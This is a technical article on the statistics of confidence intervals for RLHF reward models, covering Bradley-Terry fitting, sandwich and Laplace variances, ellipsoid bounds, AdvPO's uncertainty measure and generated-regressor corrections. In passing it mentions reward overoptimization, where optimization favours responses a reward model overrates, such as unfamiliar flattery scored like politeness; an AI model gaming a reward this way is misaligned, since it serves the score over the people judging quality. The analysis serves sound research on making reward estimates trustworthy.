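# Do confidence intervals for reward models survive learned representations?

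## What does a confidence interval for a reward model claim?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number scoring how good the response is. Developers train it on people's judgments, then train a language model to write responses that score highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The judgments are noisy and limited in number, so the score has error, and researchers have proposed confidence intervals to express it. Many of these intervals start from a numerical summary of the response and treat the summary as given, the way a medical study treats a patient's age. But the summary comes from a trained neural network, and the training often used the same judgments that later go into the interval. Whether to trust such an interval depends first on which quantity it is meant to contain, and there are several candidates.

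### From comparisons to scores

Annotators mostly compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, which is usually easier than scoring each response. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries. When asked who the president of South Africa is, one language model answered Jacob Zuma, while another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer.

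The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. The probability that an annotator prefers y to a rival y′ is then

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin. At a margin of 0, y wins 50% of the time; at 1, it wins 73% of the time, and at 2, 88%. Training searches for the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. The source of the randomness is a separate assumption. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the formula by assuming that each annotator adds a personal bias to a fixed true utility and that the difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution.

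The Bradley-Terry model suits players who are compared often. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two language models, 130 models were compared more than 1.7 million times, enough to estimate a score for each model directly. A response in a preference dataset typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses yield N/2 comparisons, and the reward model must also score responses that nobody has compared. Sun and colleagues point out that scoring responses under these conditions is only possible if they come with covariates, measured features through which one comparison provides information about others.

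Those covariates are the embedding. Engineers remove the final layer of a pretrained language model and use the rest as an encoder, which turns a prompt and response into a vector φ(x, y). The vector has 2,048 entries for the small model OPT-1.3B and 8,192 for LLaMA 70B. The reward head θ has one weight per entry, so the reward is θᵀφ(x, y) and the margin is θᵀ[φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′)]. If the encoder is frozen, fitting the head is ordinary logistic regression on embedding differences, so the usual logistic regression standard errors are available.

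### Comparisons identify margins only

Adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt leaves every margin for that prompt unchanged. More generally, any shift c(x) that depends only on the prompt leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged, so no number of comparisons between responses to the same prompt can detect it. A score of 3 for a poem and 2 for a recipe therefore doesn't show which is the better piece of work. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as a proxy with no absolute scale.

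An interval for one response's reward thus needs something to fix the level. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) requires the entries of θ to sum to zero. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) assumes that embedding differences vary in every direction, which rules out any shift that is linear in the embedding. The level then comes from the assumed linear form, since the comparisons don't determine it. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty methods, reports that when nothing fixes the level in practice, reward models trained on the same data can come to differ by constants, and the spread of their scores then looks like uncertainty although they agree on every margin. Its remedy is a penalty that pulls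 scores toward zero. An interval for a margin avoids the problem because constant shifts cancel.

### Four things the interval might be meant to cover

An interval reported for a pair of responses may be meant to cover the true reward margin, which is the difference in quality that a careful judge would find after considering everything relevant. It may instead be meant to cover the preference probability, which is the chance that an annotator drawn from the same population picks the first response, or the next label, which is a win or a loss.

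The fourth, the best linear reward, is less familiar and matters most for what follows. It is the head θ* that brings σ(θᵀ[φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′)]) as close as possible to the true preference probabilities, on average over the pairs in the data. Closeness is measured by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the Bradley-Terry training loss equals a constant plus a multiple of this average divergence, so the fitted head approaches θ* as the data grow, whether or not the true reward is linear in the embedding. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) shows similarly that the posterior of a Bayesian Bradley-Terry model concentrates around the choice model that is closest in the same sense. Because the average is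 over the pairs chosen for comparison, a different mix of pairs generally gives a different θ*.

When the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, these targets differ. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. Annotators with limited attention readily notice that B beats C but have trouble seeing that A beats either one. If the log odds of the better response winning are 0.4 for A against B, 0.4 for A against C and 2 for B against C, the majority is right in every pair. But no three scores reproduce these odds, because if A leads B by 0.4 and B leads C by 2, A must lead C by 2.4, not 0.4. With equally many comparisons of each pair, the fitted scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, which ranks B first.

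If each response has its own coordinate in the embedding, any set of scores is linear in the embedding, so the compromise scores are the best linear reward. With enough comparisons, a 95% confidence interval for the margin of A over B could run from −0.17 to −0.07.

| Target for A against B | Its value | Does the interval contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear reward margin | −0.12 | Yes |
| True reward margin | +1 | No, and the sign is wrong |
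| Probability that A wins | 0.60 | No: the interval translates to 0.46–0.48 |
| Next label (1 if A wins, 0 if B wins) | 1 or 0 | No: neither value lies between 0.46 and 0.48 |

More data makes this worse, because the interval tightens around −0.12.

The targets can also differ because of annotators' shared biases. If annotators share a preference for familiar formats, a Bradley-Terry model can fit that preference perfectly in its scores. An interval may then be right for the preference probability and the best linear reward but miss the true reward. Xing shows that comparison probabilities alone cannot separate true quality from annotators' attention and default habits. A near-even vote may mean that two responses are equally good ("hard because close") or that the difference is large and nobody noticed it ("hard because hidden"). An interval for the true reward therefore depends on an assumption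 about annotators that more labels of the same kind cannot test.

Xing finds cycles in real Chatbot Arena votes that are larger than sampling noise and that no single score per model can represent. The effect on a fitted reward is easier to see in simulation. Pukdee and colleagues generated comparisons that break the Bradley-Terry assumption while keeping a known best-fitting reward. Increasing the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072 cut the typical error relative to that reward from 0.25 to 0.07. But the average error in the preference probability fell only from 10 percentage points to 6.6, compared with 2.8 points when the assumption held.

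### Confidence, coverage and calibration

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, over repeated samples of data, produces intervals containing the target 95% of the time. That frequency is the coverage, and the stated 95% is the nominal level. A 95% credible interval is Bayesian and contains the target with 95% probability, given the prior, the model and the observed data. The two intervals are often nearly the same in large samples when the model is right, but a credible interval has no guaranteed coverage when the model is wrong. A prediction interval is meant to contain a new observation. For a preference label, it becomes a set of possible outcomes. If annotators split 60–40 on a pair, a set that contains the next label 95% of the time has to include both outcomes, so it is valid but uninformative.

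Calibration is a different property. A reward model is calibrated if, among all the pairs to which it assigns a 70% preference probability, the favored response wins about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Because this is an average over groups of pairs, a model can be calibrated while assigning the wrong probability to nearly every pair. For example, a model that assigns 50% to every pair has a calibration error of exactly zero in *RewardUQ*, because the framework scores each comparison in both orders. *RewardUQ* also measures calibration for upper and lower bounds on the preference probability, but it counts an error only when a bound falls on the wrong side of the observed frequency, so bounds of 0 and 1 would also pass.

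Coverage is harder to check because real data contain only one label for most pairs and never the underlying probability or the true reward, so researchers use simulations in which they set the true reward. Liu, Lu and Sun simulated a reward that was linear in three known features. Their nominal 95% intervals contained the true reward between 92% and 95% of the time, depending on the response and on whether there were 200, 400 or 600 comparisons. That is decent coverage, but in a setting where the best linear reward is the true reward and the features don't have to be learned.

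Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data or knowledge, while label noise is the disagreement that would remain if the preference probability were known exactly. Consider two pairs of responses, each with a predicted preference probability of 50%. For the first pair, thousands of votes have established an even split. For the second, the probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90% given the evidence. The next label has variance 0.25 in both cases, but all of it is label noise for the first pair, while for the second 0.16 is epistemic and 0.09 is noise. The Bradley-Terry model treats the reward as a fixed number and only the labels as noisy, so an interval for a reward or a margin should express only epistemic uncertainty, and its width should shrink toward zero as data accumulate. Some researchers instead model the reward itself as random, which gives the width of their intervals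 a different meaning.

### Where the encoder came from

Everything so far took φ as given. How reasonable that is depends on the data that trained the encoder.

The easiest case is a frozen encoder that was never trained on preference data. Liu, Lu and Sun take OPT-1.3B, a language model pretrained on ordinary text, remove its last layer and fit a reward head on comparisons from PRISM. Their theory assumes a "known feature mapping", which is defensible here because the preference labels played no part in choosing φ. The best linear reward is therefore a fixed target before any labels are collected, though it may be a poor one. In the *RewardUQ* experiments, methods built on frozen embeddings from generic Qwen 3 models did worse than methods that fine-tuned the network, which gives practitioners a reason to move away from this setup.

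The encoder can also be trained on separate preference data. The same experiments put new heads on encoders from Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models that had already learned from about 26 million preference pairs, and frozen-encoder methods improved markedly. Most instruction-tuned language models also fall in this category, since their makers have usually tuned them on preferences. The comparisons used to fit the head are independent of the encoder only if none of them are among the pairs it was trained on, which has to be checked. A different 26 million pairs would also have produced a different φ, with a different best linear reward, and an interval computed from the head's data alone leaves out that variation.

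Developers usually also fine-tune the encoder on the same comparisons as the head. The 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues says the usual method is to add a scalar head to a pretrained model and train all the parameters together. Zhu and colleagues note in a footnote that the embedding φ can keep learning during reward training in OpenAI's InstructGPT, but they hold it fixed to simplify the theory. Under joint training, a new sample of annotators' choices would change both the embedding and the head. The best linear reward for the learned embedding then depends on the same labels used to compute the interval, so the textbook definition of coverage, which assumes a fixed target and a random interval, doesn't apply without modification.

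### What people do with the intervals

The three main uses of confidence intervals for reward models differ in what they require of the interval and in what counts as off-distribution. Off-distribution prompts or responses are drawn from a different distribution than the training data.

Some researchers penalize uncertain rewards by subtracting a multiple of the uncertainty from the score before training a language model on it, or by sampling several responses and keeping the one with the highest lower bound. Both methods need a trustworthy lower bound on the true reward. Off-distribution responses here are the ones that optimization selects because the reward model scores them highly, and they may be rare or absent in the preference data.

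Other methods use uncertainty to choose which comparisons to send to annotators, such as the pairs whose reward margin has the largest posterior variance. Only the ranking of pairs by uncertainty matters here, so doubling the width of every interval would not change which pairs are chosen. The unlabeled pool is supposed to differ from the labeled data, and the intervals have to be wider where it does.

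The use closest to classical statistics is testing whether one response is better than another. Liu, Lu and Sun compared answers from two language models, Zephyr and Dolly, to 805 prompts from the AlpacaFarm dataset, and called a tie whenever the 95% interval for the difference in scores contained zero. Two film reviews scored 0.494 and 0.472, and the interval ran from −1.138 to 1.183, so they tied. On a request for a Bloody Mary recipe, Zephyr scored 1.445 and Dolly −0.101, with an interval from 0.384 to 2.708. This counted as a significant win for Zephyr, although its recipe used tequila instead of vodka. Dolly's answer drifted into a message about a custom order, so the verdict may well be right. The head was trained on PRISM conversations, so the AlpacaFarm test was off-distribution in both its prompts and the sources of its responses.

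Such a change of dataset can reduce even plain accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues trained linear heads on frozen Llama embeddings and tested them on UltraFeedback, which contains general instruction-following comparisons. A head trained on UltraFeedback ranked 82% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 74% for a head trained on HH-RLHF, which emphasizes safety more. The two heads also estimated different best linear rewards, so an interval with perfect coverage of the HH-RLHF target could still miss the UltraFeedback target.

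## How is the interval computed when the embedding is treated as given?

With the encoder fixed, the interval for a reward margin follows from the standard large-sample theory of logistic regression, applied to embedding differences. Bayesian methods and much of the theory of RLHF use the same formula with small changes.

### From the likelihood to the standard error

Let Δᵢ be the embedding of the first response minus the embedding of the second in comparison i. Let zᵢ be 1 if the annotator preferred the first response and 0 otherwise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-likelihood of a reward head θ is

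ℓ(θ) = Σᵢ [zᵢ log σ(θᵀΔᵢ) + (1 − zᵢ) log(1 − σ(θᵀΔᵢ))].

Its gradient is Σᵢ [zᵢ − σ(θᵀΔᵢ)]Δᵢ. This sums the prediction errors, each multiplied by the embedding difference of its pair, and the fitted head θ̂ is the one that makes the sum zero. The second derivatives measure how sharply the log-likelihood falls on either side of θ̂, and so how precisely the data determine it. With the sign reversed, they form the information matrix

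H = Σᵢ σ′(θ̂ᵀΔᵢ) ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ, where σ′(t) = σ(t)[1 − σ(t)].

The weight σ′ is 0.25 for a pair with a margin of 0, 0.20 at a margin of 1, 0.10 at 2 and 0.02 at 4. Liu and colleagues point out in their 2026 survey that a comparison is therefore most informative when the two embeddings are far apart but the outcome is uncertain. If the embeddings of two responses have the same value in a coordinate, comparing them adds nothing to that coordinate's diagonal entry in H.

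In large samples the log-likelihood is nearly quadratic around its peak, so the error in θ̂ is approximately H⁻¹ times the gradient at the true head. A label that is 1 with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is exactly the weight σ′ when the Bradley-Terry model is right. If the comparisons are also independent, the covariance of the gradient is therefore H again, and the covariance of θ̂ is H⁻¹HH⁻¹ = H⁻¹. By the central limit theorem the error is approximately normal. For a new pair with embedding difference d, the estimated margin is dᵀθ̂ and the 95% fixed-feature interval is

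dᵀθ̂ ± 1.96 √(dᵀH⁻¹d).

For example, an embedding might have two entries. The first might reflect how detailed a response is, which varies within most training pairs, and the second whether it includes a table, which rarely varies within a pair. Let θ̂ = (1, 1) and let H be diagonal with entries 100 and 4. This H is roughly the information from 510 comparisons between responses that differ by one unit in the first entry only, plus 20 comparisons where they differ by one unit in the second only.

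Consider two new pairs, each with an estimated margin of 1 and a predicted preference probability of 0.73. In the first pair, the responses differ only in detail, so d = (1, 0), the standard error is √(1/100) = 0.1 and the interval runs from 0.80 to 1.20. In the second, they differ only in the use of tables, so d = (0, 1), the standard error is √(1/4) = 0.5 and the interval runs from 0.02 to 1.98. Converted to preference probabilities, the intervals are 0.69 to 0.77 and 0.505 to 0.879.

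The width of a new pair's interval depends on the pair only through d. If an unusual response has an embedding in a region that the comparisons rarely covered, the interval widens, as it should. But if the encoder gives a new kind of flattery the same embedding as ordinary politeness, the interval will be as narrow as it is for ordinary politeness.

### When the labels don't behave as assumed

The step from H⁻¹HH⁻¹ to H⁻¹ is valid only if the labels vary as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. If they don't, the covariance of the gradient is a different matrix, J, which statisticians estimate from the squared prediction errors:

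J = Σᵢ [zᵢ − σ(θ̂ᵀΔᵢ)]² ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ.

The covariance of θ̂ is then H⁻¹JH⁻¹, known as the sandwich variance, and the standard error of a margin is √(dᵀH⁻¹JH⁻¹d).

To see the size of this correction, suppose the embedding has a single entry, which differs between the two responses by 1 in three quarters of the pairs and by 3 in the rest. Annotators pick the response with the larger entry 83% of the time when the difference is 1 and 85% of the time when it is 3. The best linear reward then has a weight of 1, which implies probabilities of 73% and 95%. The sandwich standard error is 30% larger than the ordinary one, and a nominal 95% interval from the ordinary formula would contain the best weight about 87% of the time. The ordinary interval is too narrow because the model's probabilities are too far from 50% for the pairs that differ most, which have the most influence on the fit. If the probabilities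 for those pairs were too close to 50%, the ordinary interval would be too wide.

The sandwich corrects the interval's width but does not move its center. In the earlier example of the inattentive annotators, a sandwich interval would still converge to −0.12, although the true margin is +1.

The formula also fails when comparisons are dependent, even if the Bradley-Terry model is right. The developers of InstructGPT asked annotators to rank several responses to a prompt and split each ranking of K responses into K(K − 1)/2 pairs. These pairs are not independent, since somebody who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C. Zhu and colleagues derive a sandwich variance for this case, in which the middle matrix treats each ranking as one observation. If all the responses are equally good, their variance is (K + 1)/3 times the one from H⁻¹. For rankings of four responses, the correct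 standard error is 29% larger than the ordinary one. For rankings of nine, it is 83% larger, and a nominal 95% interval based on the ordinary standard error would cover the true value only about 72% of the time.

The PRISM data have a similar structure. Liu, Lu and Sun turned each annotator's scores for several responses to a prompt into pairs, which gave 42,306 comparisons that their theory treats as independent. Pairs from the same prompt share an annotator and can share a response, so the effective sample size is probably smaller than 42,306. The sandwich can account for this too, if J sums the prediction errors within each annotator before squaring. Valid inference is harder when developers choose comparisons based on earlier labels, and the survey by Liu and colleagues describes this problem as largely open.

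### Last-layer Laplace adds a prior

A Bayesian analysis gives almost the same interval. The Laplace approximation replaces a complicated posterior with a normal distribution centered at its peak, and *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) describes how to apply it to neural networks. Engineers usually train with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which is equivalent to assuming that each weight has a normal prior with mean zero and variance τ². Ordinary training therefore already finds the peak of the posterior, and the only extra step is to compute the matrix of second derivatives there and invert it.

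In last-layer Laplace, only the reward head gets a posterior. The log-likelihood contributes H to the second derivatives and the prior contributes 1/τ² to each diagonal entry, so the standard error of a margin is

√(dᵀ(H + I/τ²)⁻¹d),

where I is the identity matrix. As τ² grows, the prior term vanishes and the fixed-feature formula returns.

The prior matters most where there is little data. With τ = 1 in the two-coordinate example, the interval for the pair that differs in detail hardly changes, from 0.80–1.20 to 0.80–1.19. For the pair that differs in the use of tables, the estimate falls from 1 to about 0.8 and the standard error from 0.50 to 0.45, so the interval from the same data becomes −0.08 to 1.68 and now includes zero.

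Suppose also that no two compared responses ever differed on a third coordinate. H then has no inverse, and the ordinary standard error for a difference along this coordinate is undefined. The Laplace approximation gives a standard error of τ per unit, which comes entirely from the prior. As Daxberger and colleagues describe, practitioners commonly set τ² by cross-validation, sometimes adding off-distribution data, or by maximizing an estimate of how probable the data are under the prior. The interval for a one-unit difference along this coordinate is −0.2 to 0.2 with τ = 0.1, and −2 to 2 with τ = 1. The tuning of τ therefore determines the interval's width in the cases where a user would most want a warning.

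The method is popular because it takes little compute and works on a network that somebody else has trained. *RewardUQ* lists two recent papers that apply it to the linear head of a reward model. The math is also simple, because the margin is linear in the head, so a normal posterior for θ implies an exactly normal posterior for the margin. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) shows most clearly what the method assumes about the encoder. It defines the last-layer posterior as a normal distribution for the last layer multiplied by a point mass, which has no variance, for all earlier parameters. For a reward model built on OPT-1.3B, the interval therefore includes uncertainty about the 2,048 weights of the head and none about the roughly 1.3 billion parameters that produce the embedding.

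### An ellipsoid around the head

Zhu and colleagues assume that the reward is linear in a "known" embedding and bound the error of the whole head at once, without relying on large-sample approximations. Let Σ be the average of ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ over n comparisons and let p be the number of entries in the embedding. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

√[(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(θ̂ − θ*)] ≤ C √[(p + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²].

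Here B is the largest allowed length of the head, λ is a small number that keeps the matrix invertible, and C is an unspecified constant. The heads that satisfy the inequality form an ellipsoid around θ̂, long in directions the comparisons rarely covered and short in directions they covered well. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the error of any margin dᵀθ̂ is at most the right-hand side times √(dᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹d). The square root has the same form as the fixed-feature standard error, except that it weights every comparison equally.

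The bound holds for all pairs at once, including pairs chosen after seeing the scores, whereas an ordinary 95% interval covers one pair chosen in advance. Zhu and colleagues use the ellipsoid to choose responses by their lowest plausible reward. They construct a problem with four possible responses in which this method works, but choosing the response with the highest estimated reward leaves an expected loss of at least 0.1, however many comparisons there are.

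However, the ellipsoid is far too large to use for actual intervals. The constant γ is the slope σ′ at a margin of LB, where L is the largest allowed length of an embedding, so the proof treats every comparison as nearly uninformative. With LB = 5, γ is 0.0066. For an embedding of 2,048 entries and training pairs with margins of about 1, the 95% interval would be about 1,500 times as wide as the ordinary one, even if C were 1. Covering all directions at once accounts for a factor of about 24, and the small value of γ accounts for most of the rest.

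In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues try to relax the assumption of a fixed embedding by letting the reward be any smooth function of the parameters, including those of the encoder. This adds a term to the bound proportional to α₂, a limit on how strongly the reward curves as the parameters change. The term is zero for a linear reward, but otherwise it does not shrink as n grows, and they write that how to remove it "remains open". In their conclusion, they list valid confidence bounds for a slowly changing embedding among the unsolved problems.

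### One estimated component gets a correction

Liu, Lu and Sun start from the same assumption but derive an interval that practitioners can compute. Their model multiplies the reward margin by each annotator's reliability, so reliable annotators follow the reward closely and unreliable ones choose almost at random. Reliability is a linear function of 38 numbers that encode recorded characteristics such as age, education and familiarity with language models.

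Since they estimate the reliability and the reward head from the same comparisons, some of the information in the data goes into the reliability. They correct for this. If I_θθ is the information about the head, I_γγ the information about the reliability coefficients and I_θγ the block that links the two, the head's effective information is

I_θθ − I_θγ I_γγ⁻¹ I_γθ.

Inverting this smaller matrix can widen the intervals but never narrows them. The embedding is also estimated, and it has far more parameters than the reliability function, but the intervals include no such correction for it because the theory treats it as known.

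Their theorems also hold the number of head weights fixed while the number of comparisons grows. The simulations in which their intervals had decent coverage used at least about 67 comparisons per reward feature. The application to PRISM fits 2,048 weights to about 34,000 training comparisons, or about 17 comparisons per weight. It isn't obvious that the large-sample approximation is good there, even with a frozen encoder.

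Their guarantee for choosing among several candidate responses requires the whole head to lie in an ellipsoid, as in Zhu and colleagues' work. They define the ellipsoid's size by a normal quantile and note that the right quantile depends on the number of parameters. The usual 1.96 is right for one reward, but an ellipsoid that contains 2,048 weights with 95% probability needs a multiplier of about 46.

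### Combining the intervals of two responses

To test whether one response is better than another, one needs the standard error of their margin. If S is the covariance matrix of the estimated head and the two embeddings are φ₁ and φ₂, the variance of the margin is

(φ₁ − φ₂)ᵀS(φ₁ − φ₂) = φ₁ᵀSφ₁ + φ₂ᵀSφ₂ − 2φ₁ᵀSφ₂.

Liu, Lu and Sun leave out the last term, arguing that the two answers are independent given the prompt because they come from different language models. But the uncertainty is about the head, and the same head scores both answers. If the head gives too much weight to detail, it overrates two detailed answers even when they come from different models, and most of the error cancels in the margin between their scores.

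For responses that are not independent, one proposed upper bound amounts to adding the half-widths of the two separate intervals. *RewardUQ* adds them for every pair. It computes the largest plausible margin by subtracting the lower bound for one response from the upper bound for the other, and counts a prediction as confident only when the two intervals don't overlap.

Adding half-widths never gives a narrower interval than the correct formula. The standard error √(vᵀSv) behaves like the length of the vector v, so by the triangle inequality, the length of φ₁ − φ₂ is at most the length of φ₁ plus the length of φ₂. The two are equal only if the embeddings point in opposite directions or one of them has zero length. Adding variances without the cross term can make the interval too narrow or too wide. The table uses the two-coordinate example again, with an estimated margin of 1 in both rows.

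| Embeddings of the two responses | Correct 95% interval | Variances added | Half-widths added |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) and (2, 1) | 0.80 to 1.20 | −0.56 to 2.56 | −1.20 to 3.20 |
| (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5) | 0.02 to 1.98 | 0.31 to 1.69 | 0.02 to 1.98 |

In the first row, the responses are similar, and both shortcuts make a clear difference look like a tie. In the second row, the responses are on opposite sides of zero, and adding variances makes the interval too narrow.

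The first row is probably closer to practice, since two answers to the same prompt tend to have a lot in common. The two published examples fit this, though they can't settle it. The film reviews and the Bloody Mary recipes that Liu, Lu and Sun compared have little to do with each other, yet the half-width of the interval is 1.16 in both cases. A component shared by nearly all embeddings could explain this match if it dominated each separate variance. That component would cancel in the correct formula, which could make the intervals much narrower.

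Overly wide intervals don't reduce coverage, but they hide real differences between responses. The calibration measure for bounds in *RewardUQ* doesn't penalize the extra width.

### AdvPO's matrix and its missing constant

The distinction between single embeddings and differences matters even more when it enters the information matrix itself. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, propose AdvPO, a method that trains a language model against the most pessimistic reward head in a confidence region. They take the embeddings from the trained reward model and define the uncertainty of a response as

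b √(φᵀM⁻¹φ), where M = λI + Σᵢ (φᵢ₁φᵢ₁ᵀ + φᵢ₂φᵢ₂ᵀ)

and φᵢ₁ and φᵢ₂ are the embeddings of the two responses in comparison i.

Each comparison thus enters M as two separate responses. A little algebra shows what this adds:

φ₁φ₁ᵀ + φ₂φ₂ᵀ = ½(φ₁ − φ₂)(φ₁ − φ₂)ᵀ + ½(φ₁ + φ₂)(φ₁ + φ₂)ᵀ.

A comparison provides information only about the difference term, which also appears in the fixed-feature formula. The sum term is large wherever the two responses have something in common, and comparing them there is uninformative.

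In an example that Zhu and colleagues use for another purpose, one prompt has two responses with embeddings (1, 1) and (1, 0). Suppose the first entry measures formality. Both responses are equally formal, so comparing them gives no information about whether annotators like formality. Still, with λ = 1 and before multiplying by b, AdvPO's formula assigns an uncertainty of 0.10 to one additional unit of formality after 100 comparisons, and 0.01 after 10,000. If M were built only from differences between the two embeddings, the uncertainty would be 1 in both cases, the same as with no data.

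The error arises in the proof, where Zhang and colleagues treat the two responses of a pair as separate terms. They follow an argument from bandit problems, in which a learner observes a separate outcome for each option it tries, but a comparison has only one outcome. The prediction errors for the two responses are equal and opposite, so the terms combine into a multiple of φ₁ − φ₂. In the example, the heads (1, 1) and (5, 1) predict the same probability for every comparison, so no amount of data could distinguish them. Yet for any fixed b, a region based on M eventually excludes one of them.

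M is still a reasonable measure of how unfamiliar a response is, because φᵀM⁻¹φ is large when the embedding is unlike those in the training data, so a method that only needs to detect unfamiliar responses could work well with it. But it doesn't give a confidence interval for a reward learned from comparisons. The multiplier b doesn't change this, because Zhang and colleagues choose b² from 1, 5, 10 and 15 according to how training goes, so the region has no nominal confidence level.

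They look only at the last layer because they expect the head to be the weak point. Pretraining on huge amounts of text produces embeddings that are useful for many tasks, whereas the head depends entirely on the preference data. They cite studies in which retraining only the last layer made a network much more robust. This is decent evidence that a good head often exists for a given embedding, but not that the embedding has no error, particularly in their setup, where training on the preference data adjusts the encoder and the head together.

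Their theorem does contain a term for the encoder. It assumes an infinitely wide network, in which training moves each parameter so little that the network behaves like a linear model around its starting point. The true reward is then a linear function of the embedding plus a remainder, which depends on how far the ideal encoder parameters are from their starting values. Zhang and colleagues bound this remainder by a constant, so the full inequality is

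|true reward − estimated reward| ≤ b √(φᵀM⁻¹φ) + constant.

They then drop the constant because it is the same for every response and doesn't affect which responses look more uncertain. That is correct for ranking responses by this bound, but an interval needs the constant. If the first term is 0.2 and the constant is 0.5, the inequality only guarantees that the true reward is within 0.7 of the estimate. Even the ranking may not match the actual errors, because the constant is only a bound on the remainder, which varies from one response to the next. Unlike the first term, the constant doesn't shrink as comparisons accumulate.

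## What changes when the covariates were themselves estimated?

The fixed-feature interval treats embedding differences as data, although they come from an encoder whose parameters were estimated. Economists ran into the same problem in the many models where wages or output depend on the inflation people expect. Nobody observes expectations, so researchers fitted a forecasting regression and used its predictions as a covariate in a second regression. In an influential 1984 paper, Adrian Pagan called such covariates generated regressors.

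Murphy and Topel (1985), in *Estimation and Inference in Two-Step Econometric Models*, gave a general formula for correct standard errors and showed that ignoring the error in the first regression biases tests in the second "even in large samples". More data doesn't help if the errors in the two regressions shrink at the same rate. Researchers were slow to adopt the correction. Hoffman (1987), in *Two-Step Generalized Least Squares Estimators in Multi-equation*, noted that they often still treated generated regressors as ordinary ones, and Oxley and McAleer (1993), in *Econometric Issues in Macroeconomic Models with Generated Regressors*, warned of the same practice in tests of whether money growth affects output.

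### How error in the first step reaches the second

Let η be the parameters of the first step and θ those of the second. The first step yields an estimate η̂ with variance V₁. The second step plugs in η̂ and finds the θ that maximizes its own log-likelihood. Let V₂ be the variance that ordinary software reports for θ̂. In large samples,

θ̂ − θ* ≈ V₂[s − C(η̂ − η*)].

Here s is the gradient of the second log-likelihood at the true parameters, and C measures how fast that gradient falls as η rises. Ordinary software accounts only for s. Hardin (2002), in *The robust variance estimator for two-stage models*, writes the full variance as

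V₂ + V₂(CV₁Cᵀ − RV₁Cᵀ − CV₁Rᵀ)V₂,

where R is the covariance between the gradients of the two steps. The term with CV₁Cᵀ is the first-step error that passes through to θ̂, and it can only add variance. If the two steps use separate data, R is zero and the ordinary standard error is never too large. If they share data, the terms in R can push either way. In some estimators of treatment effects, plugging in an estimated η even gives a more precise answer than plugging in the true one.

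Hardin uses a logistic regression to predict whether each of 100 credit card applications succeeds. A second regression uses the predicted probability, along with age, income and monthly spending, to explain the number of derogatory reports on the applicant's record. The ordinary standard error for spending is 0.0020, which makes the coefficient highly significant. Murphy and Topel's formula gives 0.0043, and the coefficient is no longer significant at the 5% level, even though spending isn't in the first regression. A sandwich version of the correction gives 0.0030, which makes the coefficient significant again, so the size of the correction is uncertain with 100 observations. In Hardin's simulations with correct models and 1,000 observations, nominal 95% intervals from both versions covered the true coefficients about 95% of the time.

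The correction vanishes if C is zero. This happens when the generated regressor has no effect on the outcome, because errors in an irrelevant covariate don't matter. The ordinary standard error is therefore fine for testing whether the covariate has any effect. For a reward model, that would test whether the embedding predicts preferences at all, and hardly anyone doubts that it does. Statisticians also make C zero by design, by constructing estimators for which small first-step errors cancel. The correction is negligible if the first step has so much more data than the second that V₁ is tiny.

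Researchers who don't want to derive C and R usually bootstrap both steps. They resample the units with replacement, repeat both steps on each new sample, and compute the variance of the final estimates across many samples. The documentation of PanelBox, a software library for data that follow the same units over time, describes this procedure. For a reward model, the units should be annotators or prompts instead of single comparisons. Each repetition retrains the network, so 200 bootstrap samples take 200 training runs. Refitting only the head on each sample takes much less compute, but it leaves out the encoder's error, just as the fixed-feature interval does.

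### The full-network variance is never smaller

In a reward model, η contains the encoder's parameters, often billions of them. The margin of a new pair is θᵀd(η), where d(η) is the embedding difference. The margin's gradient g consists of a head part, d, and an encoder part, q, which is the change in the margin per unit change in each encoder parameter with the head held fixed.

Suppose developers fit the head and encoder together by maximum likelihood, and let I now be the information matrix for all the parameters. Its blocks are I_θθ = H for the head, I_ηη for the encoder and I_θη for the cross terms between them. If the model is correct and I is invertible, the large-sample variance of the margin is gᵀI⁻¹g, whereas the fixed-feature interval uses dᵀH⁻¹d.

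To compare them, take any direction v in which the parameters could change. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

(gᵀv)² = [(I^(−1/2)g)ᵀ(I^(1/2)v)]² ≤ (gᵀI⁻¹g)(vᵀIv),

with equality at v = I⁻¹g. The full variance is therefore a maximum:

gᵀI⁻¹g = max over v ≠ 0 of (gᵀv)²/(vᵀIv).

Freezing the encoder restricts v to directions (u, 0), which change only the head. The ratio is then (dᵀu)²/(uᵀHu), and its maximum is dᵀH⁻¹d by the same argument. A maximum over fewer directions cannot be larger, so gᵀI⁻¹g ≥ dᵀH⁻¹d for every pair.

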